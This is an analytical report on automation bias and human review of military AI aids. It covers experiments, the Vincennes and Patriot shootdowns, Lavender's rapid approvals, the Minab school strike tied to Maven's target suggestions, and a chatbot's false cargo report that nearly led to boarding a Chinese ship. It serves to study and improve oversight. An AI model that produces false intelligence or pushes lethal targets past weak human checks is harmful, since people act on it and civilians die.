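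The most convincing explanation is that participants had no time to get used to a reliable aid. The usual fear is that operators will stop checking an aid after seeing it get things right for weeks. The Australian and American participants had only ten or twelve trials, with an aid that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The US sonar operators in the fatigue experiment, who worked with an automatic cue for hours, accepted more than a fifth of its wrong suggestions. Their task differed in many ways from identifying aircraft, but the result suggests that military training alone does not prevent deference.

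Kahn and colleagues favour training as an explanation but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets knew more about it than the public did and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. However, once the analysis controlled for cadet status, a participant's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the main cause.

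The two groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets but only 43% of the public sample, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. To find out whether training helps, researchers could randomly assign cadets to receive it before or after the test.

The kind of decision may also matter. Officers who doubt a proposed strike can decline it, and the harm from declining may be uncertain or distant. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action. An air-defence operator facing a possible attack cannot decline as safely, because rejecting a "hostile" label may let a missile through. Doubts about an algorithm could therefore lead people to refuse to bomb a building, but not to hold fire when their own ship may be under attack. Researchers could separate distrust of algorithms from reluctance to strike by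 having the algorithm recommend holding fire on a target that the officer wants to attack.

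## What real military incidents show

Experimenters can't ethically make volunteers believe a missile is about to hit them, but some real crews have believed it. Official inquiries into shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 reconstructed what those crews and their machines did. Three later incidents involved intelligence and the choice of targets, and the people deciding were probably in less danger. Much less of the record on those three is public.

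### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

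The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the plane as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the plane as civilian and climbing. The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only the claim that Aegis showed the plane climbing. Aegis correctly recorded the plane's height, speed and transponder code, but it did not determine what kind of aircraft it was. The track began with the label "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves.

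| Flight 655 | Aegis data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height just before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed just before firing | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which military aircraft use |

The false military code probably came from an operator's mistake. Operators had to choose which part of the sky to query when reading a transponder. This operator apparently left the setting on Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, and picked up a military aircraft at the airport. The operator also looked for the airliner, which had left 27 minutes late, in a timetable of commercial flights and missed it.

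The crew's false reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain, because Fogarty's team found nothing in the recorded data to support them. The team concluded that some of the crew, once convinced they faced an F-14, unconsciously distorted later information to fit, an effect it called "scenario fulfillment". Some later analysts suspect a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number, and the old one had passed to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's descent.

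The display made either mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small panel of numbers. To tell whether the plane was climbing, they had to remember earlier readings, and acute stress tends to impair that kind of memory.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to shoot when the plane was 20 miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away, while his crew broadcast warnings that the airliner did not answer. One officer told him that the plane might be commercial. But while he waited, he also received more false reports that it was descending.

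Of the five episodes, this one has the strongest evidence of stress. The ship was in a gunfight at high speed, and a hard turn had sent loose objects flying around the operations room. Kahn and colleagues add that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, the year before. The inquiry concluded that stress and lack of time had probably contributed, but did not name fatigue. It based this conclusion on interviews and circumstances, not on physiological measurements of the crew.

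The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The Sides was not in the gunfight, which suggests that combat affected judgement on the Vincennes, but the comparison is rough because the two captains were also hearing different reports from their crews. The Navy set up its research programme on tactical decisions under stress in response to the shooting.

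### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air- and missile-defence system, has modes similar to those of Aegis. Operators can identify each track themselves, or Patriot can identify and rank threats and leave the firing to them. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. The two services used these options differently, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Navy taught Aegis crews that parts of the system could fail and that the responsibility was theirs. The Army made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills.

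On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the plane's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery's crew could not easily check with anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

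The operators could see only a symbol on a screen, its label and its track. They believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. Even operators who could not spot the error could therefore have avoided acting on it by giving the system more time to correct itself. Few experiments test this kind of harm from haste.

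The board put much of the blame on training. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats rather than learning to recognise false alarms. The board did not list stress or fatigue among the causes, although it was the middle of the night and the crew thought they were under attack.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. This time, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby as a precaution after the Tornado was lost. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered them to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. An operator had chosen to fire at the Tornado, but perhaps nobody intended to fire at the Hornet. (In a third incident, which killed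 nobody, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile site.)

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. They were designed for heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With two aircraft shot down by mistake, the error rate was about 0.005% per sortie, which sounds tiny. But for the tracks that Patriot fired at,

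share that were hostile = 9 / (9 + 2) = 82%

Nearly one in five of the labels that led to a shot was therefore wrong. A crew trained mostly on real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many mistakes.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Lavender is Israeli military software that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham revealed details of its use. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

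The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and that the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. Checking a target's sex catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman, so even a rested and careful officer who checked nothing else would have missed every wrongly marked man. At 20 seconds a name, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

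The officers said that this pace came from superiors who kept demanding more targets. There was no incoming missile forcing them to decide quickly. Emotional strain may also have mattered, because many of the soldiers had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October. One officer trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that the rules required human intelligence to corroborate Lavender's suggestions, but that officials relaxed this requirement during the war and some soldiers ignored it.

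Both the officers and the military could therefore be describing real practice. The 20-second reviews may have been how some officers worked during the first weeks, or the last step in a longer process for some targets. Neither side has published records of how long reviewers took or how many names they rejected, so the anonymous testimony remains the main evidence that reviews were rushed.

### The Minab school strike, 2026

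On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers.

Few other facts are firmly established. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that archived copies of the school's website show the school was next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They also report that an initial US military investigation found US forces likely responsible, although President Trump said in June that he didn't think so. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command runs the war, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva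 World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

The Pentagon opened a further inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Explanations of the error therefore come from journalists' sources, many of them anonymous.

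#### Old data

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The New York Times reported that the satellite images were seven years old.

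If these accounts are right, the reviewers and the software relied on the same mistake, so repeated reviews would have added little protection. Three independent reviewers who each had a 50% chance of noticing the school would all have missed it only 12.5% of the time, but reviewers who all consulted the same outdated entry and images would probably have made the same error.

It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

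#### The role of AI

Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame the strike partly on ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account. Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, and people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti thinks AI might even have prevented the error, since an internet search could have found the school.

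But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had entered in the database long before. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, his statement does not show how carefully that person checked the recommendation.

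#### Staffing and tempo

The military had also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. In 2025, the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

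US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of about 430 a day, according to O'Connor. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The Decoder reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That total is similar to the number struck, but this does not mean that the suggested targets were the ones struck.

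A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people can review targets at once and can start days or years before the strike. How long the review takes depends on staffing. If each of 1,000 targets needed ten minutes from a specialist in civilian harm, ten specialists could finish in about 17 hours each, while one would need a week without sleep. No published account shows that the team was supposed to check every target, or that it would have checked this one.

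Haste is therefore plausible but unproven. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind AI-supported strikes, but he was speaking generally. No public evidence establishes how long the reviewers spent on the Minab compound, how many hours they had worked or how stressed they were.

#### Changes to targeting

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

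These changes directly address the reported failure, although Maven still can't correct the official databases itself. They also give reviewers a new kind of advice to rely on. A busy reviewer may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a site is safe to strike, which would be an error of omission if Maven had missed a school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, the military can't tell whether the new warnings work.

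Witnesses at a September hearing in Washington also doubted that human approval is enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

During the same war, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst's report spread across the military.

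Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what followed. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, and found that the analyst had produced it with AI's help. One source called the report "entirely false".

The newsletter article *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), which argues against AI targeting, says that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. If so, the second step may have made the error harder to catch, because readers would have seen a format that normally indicates a trained analyst's work.

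Nobody has publicly explained how the error arose, or identified the chatbot, the ship or its actual cargo. The chatbot may have misread the manifest, drawn a wrong conclusion from the intercepts or invented the cargo. It is also unknown whether the analyst compared the answer with the manifest, or whether a second person reviewed the report before it circulated.

How officials caught the error is just as unclear, and matters more for judging the risk. They may have found it through a check they make before every such operation, in which case the safeguard worked, though late. Or someone may have happened to ask the right question, in which case another false report could get through.

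There is no evidence either way on whether the analyst was under strain. The US was at war, so they may well have been hurried or tired, but the published accounts don't establish how much time they had, what shift they were on or how they felt. Brittiney V places the command in Hawaii, far from the fighting, so fear of attack is an unlikely cause.

### Deference, rejection and unclear cases

| Episode | Time to decide | Strain with support in the record | Response to the machine |
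|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | About 3 min 40 s | Stress and haste | Closest to rejection |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Haste | Deference |
| Patriot and the Hornet | Very short | Haste | Unclear |
| Lavender | Reportedly 20 s a name | Haste, according to officers | Deference, if the officers are right |
| Minab | Unknown | None established | Unclear |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | None established | Deference by the analyst, probably |

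The loss of the Tornado is the clearest case of deference, because the system mislabelled the aircraft and trained operators acted on the label. They had no good evidence against it, though, so even a calm and sceptical crew might have fired. In the Hornet case, the operator did not mean to fire and so was not following the system's advice. The Army had deferred to the system earlier, when it made automatic engagement the default.

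If Abraham's sources are right, the Lavender approvals also reflect a decision made higher up the chain of command. Officers ordered to accept the list may do so while privately doubting it. More training in spotting the software's errors would then help little unless commanders also gave officers the time and authority to reject names.

The Vincennes case is better evidence that people under stress can misread a machine than that they distrust it, although Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of bias against automation. Of the five cases, it comes closest to a rejection, because the crew acted against correct data on their own displays. But Aegis never advised them that the plane was an airliner, and nothing suggests that they read the correct height and disbelieved it. They also accepted a misleading reading from their equipment, the military transponder code.

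In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, which is automation bias. The officers who prepared to board the ship may not have known that a chatbot was involved, so they were relying on what looked like a colleague's work. This is worrying because people in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments preferred human analysts' work, and wariness of AI doesn't protect readers who don't know that AI produced the report.

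The Pentagon hasn't published enough to show whether Minab was a case of deference to AI. If Maven proposed the site and a reviewer who had current images approved it without looking at them, the reviewer deferred to Maven. If the reviewer studied the only images available and those images predated the school, the reviewer would probably have made the same mistake without Maven.

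## Why live operations are hard to measure

To learn how often reviewers catch Maven's mistakes, and whether they catch fewer when hurried or tired, researchers need data on many decisions, including the ones that turned out well. For each decision, they need to know what the aid advised, what the person did, how much strain the person was under and what the right answer was. If the Pentagon published everything it knows about Minab, readers might learn whether a reviewer deferred to Maven that day, but they wouldn't learn how often reviewers catch its mistakes or whether strain makes them catch fewer.

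### Targets that nobody strikes

The right answer is often the hardest thing to establish. If an officer rejects a proposed strike, nobody may ever learn who was in the building. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and their usual example is bail. Once a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up for trial, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as foster care, appear only for cases an agency chose to investigate.

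When nobody investigates the proposals people reject, the missing data can hide almost everything about how well they check an aid. In an invented example, reviewers consider 1,000 strikes that an aid proposes and approve 800. Investigators later establish that 760 of the 800 had valid targets and 40 did not, but nobody investigates the 200 rejected strikes.

| If the 200 rejected targets were | Aid's reliability | Right advice accepted (a) | Error-catching rate (d) |
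|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | 96% | 79% | 0% |
| Half valid | 86% | 88% | 71% |
| All invalid | 76% | 100% | 83% |

The same records could therefore come from reviewers who caught none of the aid's errors or from reviewers who caught five in six. Real records would be less informative still, because a strike can destroy the evidence of who was there.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy, which is to compare people who handle similar cases. For example, two officers might receive strike proposals at random. Of every 100, the stricter officer approves 60, and 3 of those prove to be mistakes. The more lenient one approves 90, and 9 prove to be mistakes. If the lenient officer approves everything that the stricter one would, the stricter officer's 30 additional rejections prevent 6 mistaken strikes and block 24 valid ones. The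 comparison provides no information about the 10 proposals that both reject, and the method fails if the two officers look for different things. An army could learn more about rejected targets by keeping a random sample of them under surveillance until it knew who was there.

### Hard cases come at frightening moments

Even with perfect ground truth, live records would still confound the effects of stress with those of task difficulty. The crew of the Vincennes had to identify an ambiguous aircraft during a gun battle. On a quiet day they would have been calmer, but they would also have had easier aircraft to identify.

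A crew could seem impaired by stress when it was only facing harder tracks. For example, a crew might catch 60% of the aid's errors on easy tracks and 30% on hard ones, regardless of stress. If 80% of the errors on quiet days are on easy tracks, the crew catches 54% of all errors (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%). If only 20% are on easy tracks during attacks, it catches 36%. The records would show an 18-point drop during attacks, entirely because more of the errors were on hard tracks.

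Analysts could limit the comparison to tracks of similar difficulty, but they would have to judge difficulty from what the system recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker such as a judge may act on information missing from the data. An air-defence officer may likewise have heard a radio warning that the system did not record. A better approach is to replay the recorded tracks, with the same advice and time limit, to a crew that is rested and safe. Both crews then face equally hard tracks, though the second crew must not know the outcome.

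Researchers also can't see what the same person would have decided without the aid. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo might have read the manifest correctly alone, or made a similar mistake more slowly. Shereshevsky raises this question about whole wars, asking whether armies in bitter urban fighting would cause much less destruction without AI aids, or would still attack as many lawful targets as their staff could find.

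If cases are randomly assigned to come with or without advice, the difference between the two groups estimates the aid's average effect. It doesn't show which individual decisions the aid changed.

### What investigations and logs leave out

Investigators usually start from a disaster or a near miss. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, for instance, reports a letter from Democratic lawmakers to defence officials about AI-assisted operations that may have gone wrong. Such inquiries can reveal causes, but they can't show what share of errors people catch, because they leave out the errors that were caught. In 2003, two wrong labels from the Patriot missile system ended in the loss of friendly aircraft. Crews caught 90% of the wrong labels if they rejected 18 others, but 0% if they rejected none.

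Secrecy also limits the evidence. The US sonar operators in the fatigue experiment used a cue whose exact reliability is secret, so outsiders can't work out how well the cue would have performed alone. In live operations, the targets and the intelligence behind them are usually secret too.

Complete logs would help, but they record actions rather than reasons. Researchers could use a log to check the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, but not to tell whether an officer had studied the file the day before or merely glanced at the name. In both cases, the log would show the same click after 20 seconds.

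### Heart rate, cortisol and eye movements

Researchers who can't see a person's reasoning sometimes measure the body instead. Each of the common measures captures something real:

| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | Running, heat and excitement also raise it |
| Cortisol in saliva | The slower hormonal response to stress | It lags the event by many minutes and also varies with the time of day |
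| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, and for how long | A person can look at a number and misread it |
| Wearable sensors | Pulse, breathing, movement and estimated sleep | Scores for "stress" or "alertness" are estimates from these signals |

Cortisol rises slowly, so a sample taken half an hour after a ten-second decision might show that the operator was stressed, but not which of several decisions was made under the most stress. Eye tracking is better suited to quick decisions. It is most informative when it shows that an operator never looked at something, such as a track's altitude, and so can't have read it from the screen. An operator who did look may still have drawn the wrong conclusion, or may have read the altitude of another aircraft, as some analysts suspect happened on the Vincennes.

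Different kinds of stress also show up in different measurements. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to one of three stressors during a multitasking simulation: time pressure alone, time pressure with a disturbing noise, or time pressure while being judged by others. Breathing rate and people's own ratings of stress and workload rose in the stressful runs, but heart rate clearly separated the stressful run from the easy ones only in the group being judged. A heart monitor might therefore detect an operator's stress when a commander is watching but miss it when the operator is only short of time.

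Nicole and colleagues hope that AI systems will use such signals to detect stress as it happens. But a system that detects stress does not necessarily detect bad decisions. After the sonar operators had been awake all night, their wristbands showed much lower alertness, yet the operators found about as many targets as before. Their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, a change that wristbands do not measure.

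Even a signal that was linked to errors would raise many false alarms. Suppose people in a job get 5% of decisions wrong, and a device flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 40% of the right ones. Over 1,000 decisions, it would flag 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 380 of the 950 right ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be about right decisions.

Physiological measures can still confirm that people were under strain, which several of the experiments on time pressure and high stakes never checked. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI systems in realistic use, includes physiological assessments of operators among its methods. Testers would also have to count right and wrong decisions.

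### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory experimenters know the ground truth because they write the answers themselves, but they can ethically impose only mild stress. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, give the example of simulated combat vehicles, which can't realistically or ethically make people feel the danger of war. They add that researchers often have to simplify the work to make a simulation feasible. Because the stress is mild, laboratory studies may understate the effects of fear, though nobody knows whether those effects grow steadily with the danger or change abruptly at some point.

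Most volunteers are students or members of the public, and studies often have too few of them to detect a modest effect. Trained crews know the task better, which should help them catch errors, but they may also have grown used to a reliable aid.

Wrong advice is also far more common in experiments than it should be in live operations. The aid in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field one that unreliable. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues cite research in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* showing that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. If the same holds for an aid's mistakes, people who catch half of them in a laboratory would catch less than half at work.

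Many of the aids are not real either. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly plays the machine. In other studies, the aid gives answers that the experimenters scripted. Cohen and colleagues warn that such aids may do things that real ones can't. The gap between simulated and real aids has narrowed as AI has improved, and the city-council experiment used a working chatbot.

A script can spread an aid's errors evenly over easy and hard cases, whereas a real aid often fails on the same blurred or jammed tracks that the operator gets wrong. In the invented jamming example, that difference alone cut the share of errors caught from 80% to 57.5%.

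These distortions don't all push results in the same direction, so nobody can correct laboratory figures by simply raising or lowering them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of an AI system may also not match its performance in operations.

### How many decisions a study needs

Because good aids are seldom wrong, a field study has to cover a great many decisions. Suppose researchers want to know whether strain lowers the error-catching rate from 50% to 35%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of wrong-advice cases they need in each condition, calm and strained, is

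n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] / (d₁ − d₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance, while d₁ and d₂ are the two error-catching rates. Putting in 0.50 and 0.35 gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

Only wrong advice counts towards the 167, so the number of decisions depends on how often the aid errs:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Decisions needed in each condition |
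|---|---|
| 50% | 334 |
| 10% | 1,670 |
| 5% | 3,340 |
| 1% | 16,700 |

With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would need about 3,300 decisions with known answers from calm people and another 3,300 from people under strain. Experimenters like unreliable aids because they produce enough wrong-advice cases in fewer decisions. To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 1,560 wrong-advice cases in each condition, which at the same 5% error rate means more than 31,000 decisions per condition.

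The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't if the same few people make them all. One careless operator can produce dozens of similar mistakes. If each person or crew contributes m wrong-advice cases, and ρ measures how alike those cases turn out (0 for no more alike than anyone else's, 1 for identical), the number needed rises to

n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 10 cases each and a ρ of 0.1, that is 167 × 1.9, or about 317.

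If the reported 90% accuracy is right, Lavender's list contained about 3,700 errors, 22 times as many as one condition requires. But no published record identifies which entries were wrong, so the large number alone is not enough.

### Planted test cases

Airports can test screeners during live work by using software that occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If the screener lets a bag with a fake item through, the system records a miss.

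Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They first asked how many fake threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per person were enough for a consistency score of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. The standard formula for lengthening a test by a factor k is

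new consistency = k × old / [1 + (k − 1) × old]

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many fake threats. Even reaching 0.7 took 93 fake threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because by then most screeners were finding nearly all of them. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images.

The researchers then compared these scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on the fake threats. However, detection rates were higher for the fakes, so a screener who finds 90% of fake bombs probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones. The system also kept no usable record of false alarms, so d′ can't be calculated.

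Planted cases can also reveal the effects of strain. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites an earlier study, based on data from such tests, in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

The machines at Buser's airport had no automatic explosive detection, so the scores measure how people performed without that kind of aid. To study reliance on an aid, testers would have to plant wrong *advice*, such as a proposal to strike a building they know is a school. If 20 reviewers each judged 100 proposals a day and 3% of the proposals were planted, the unit would produce 60 test cases a day and reach 167 in about three days, but waiting for enough strained shifts would take longer.

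Someone might act on a planted test case. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship spread across the military before anyone caught it, and a planted report could do the same. The software would have to stop every planted case before it reached anyone who could fire. That seems feasible for a queue of proposed targets that people review hours ahead. But when an air-defence crew has ten seconds to decide, a fake track could distract them from a real missile, so those tests belong in a simulator.

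### Comparing crews with and without an aid

A safer first step is to run the aid beside a crew that can't see its advice. This scores the person alone and the aid alone on the same real cases, which gives two of the three scores that a fair comparison needs. It also shows whether the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In the jamming example, both would be wrong on 4.25% of tracks, compared with 2% if their mistakes were unrelated. Investigators could save effort by concentrating on cases where the two disagree, but they would also have to check a random sample of the cases where they agree to find shared mistakes. Since the crew doesn't see the advice, this method can't show whether people would follow it.

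To measure a decision aid's effect, an army could introduce it in stages. Most forces can't equip every unit at once, so they could draw lots to decide the order. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% in units that have the aid, and from 70% to 76% in units still waiting, the aid's estimated effect is 4 percentage points rather than 10. To learn how strain changes that effect, researchers would make the same comparison separately for rested and tired shifts. The weaknesses are that there may be only a handful of units, the software may change halfway through, and someone still has to establish the right answers.

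Simulating whole missions with tired crews seems to be the best way to answer the main question. In a simulation, nobody dies, and researchers know the correct answers and can decide who is tired. Each crew would work one long mission rested and another after a real night shift, in random order so that the effects of practice weren't mistaken for those of fatigue. Only some missions would include the aid. Its errors would be rare and would come after a long run of good advice, in situations where the real system fails.

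With 200 labels per mission and 5% of them wrong, each crew would face 10 errors. If one group of crews worked rested and another worked tired, the 317 cases calculated above would require about 32 crews in each group. Testing the same crews in both conditions should reduce that number, because each crew is then compared with itself. The study would be large, but armed forces are better placed than most to run it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that armed forces have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and training. For example, they can order a crew into a simulator at four in the morning. They still can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, so the study would measure the effects of fatigue and haste better than those of fear.

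### Official testing rules

The US Department of Defense's testing manual, in force since December 2024, already requires testers to collect data on whether users recognise and react to a system's unexpected behaviour. A tester could meet that requirement by planting wrong advice and counting how often operators catch it. But the manual's list of human-machine measures doesn't include stress, fatigue or time pressure, so testing only rested operators might also be enough. The manual also excludes generative AI, the kind behind the false report on the Chinese ship.

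The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says it is critical to test human-machine teaming and to check whether users' trust matches what the system can do. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's measures of such teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

Congress has since required a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the framework is due in June 2027 and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act sets no minimum level of performance, and it defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. The department might therefore not have to assess a targeting aid that only a few dozen people use, however much depends on it.

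Proposals from 2026 go further. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require tests in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents and create a shared repository of failures and near misses. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require new tests after any major software update or change of environment. It would give the Pentagon's test director 18 months to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. A House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents, which Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for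 DoD* describes.

Shared records of near misses would correct some of the bias towards disasters, because they would include errors that someone caught in time. They would still omit errors nobody noticed, and researchers could not calculate an incident rate from them unless they also covered ordinary decisions. To be useful for studying strain, each entry would need to include the aid's advice, how much time the person had, what they opened on the screen, how long they had been awake and the right answer once it was known.

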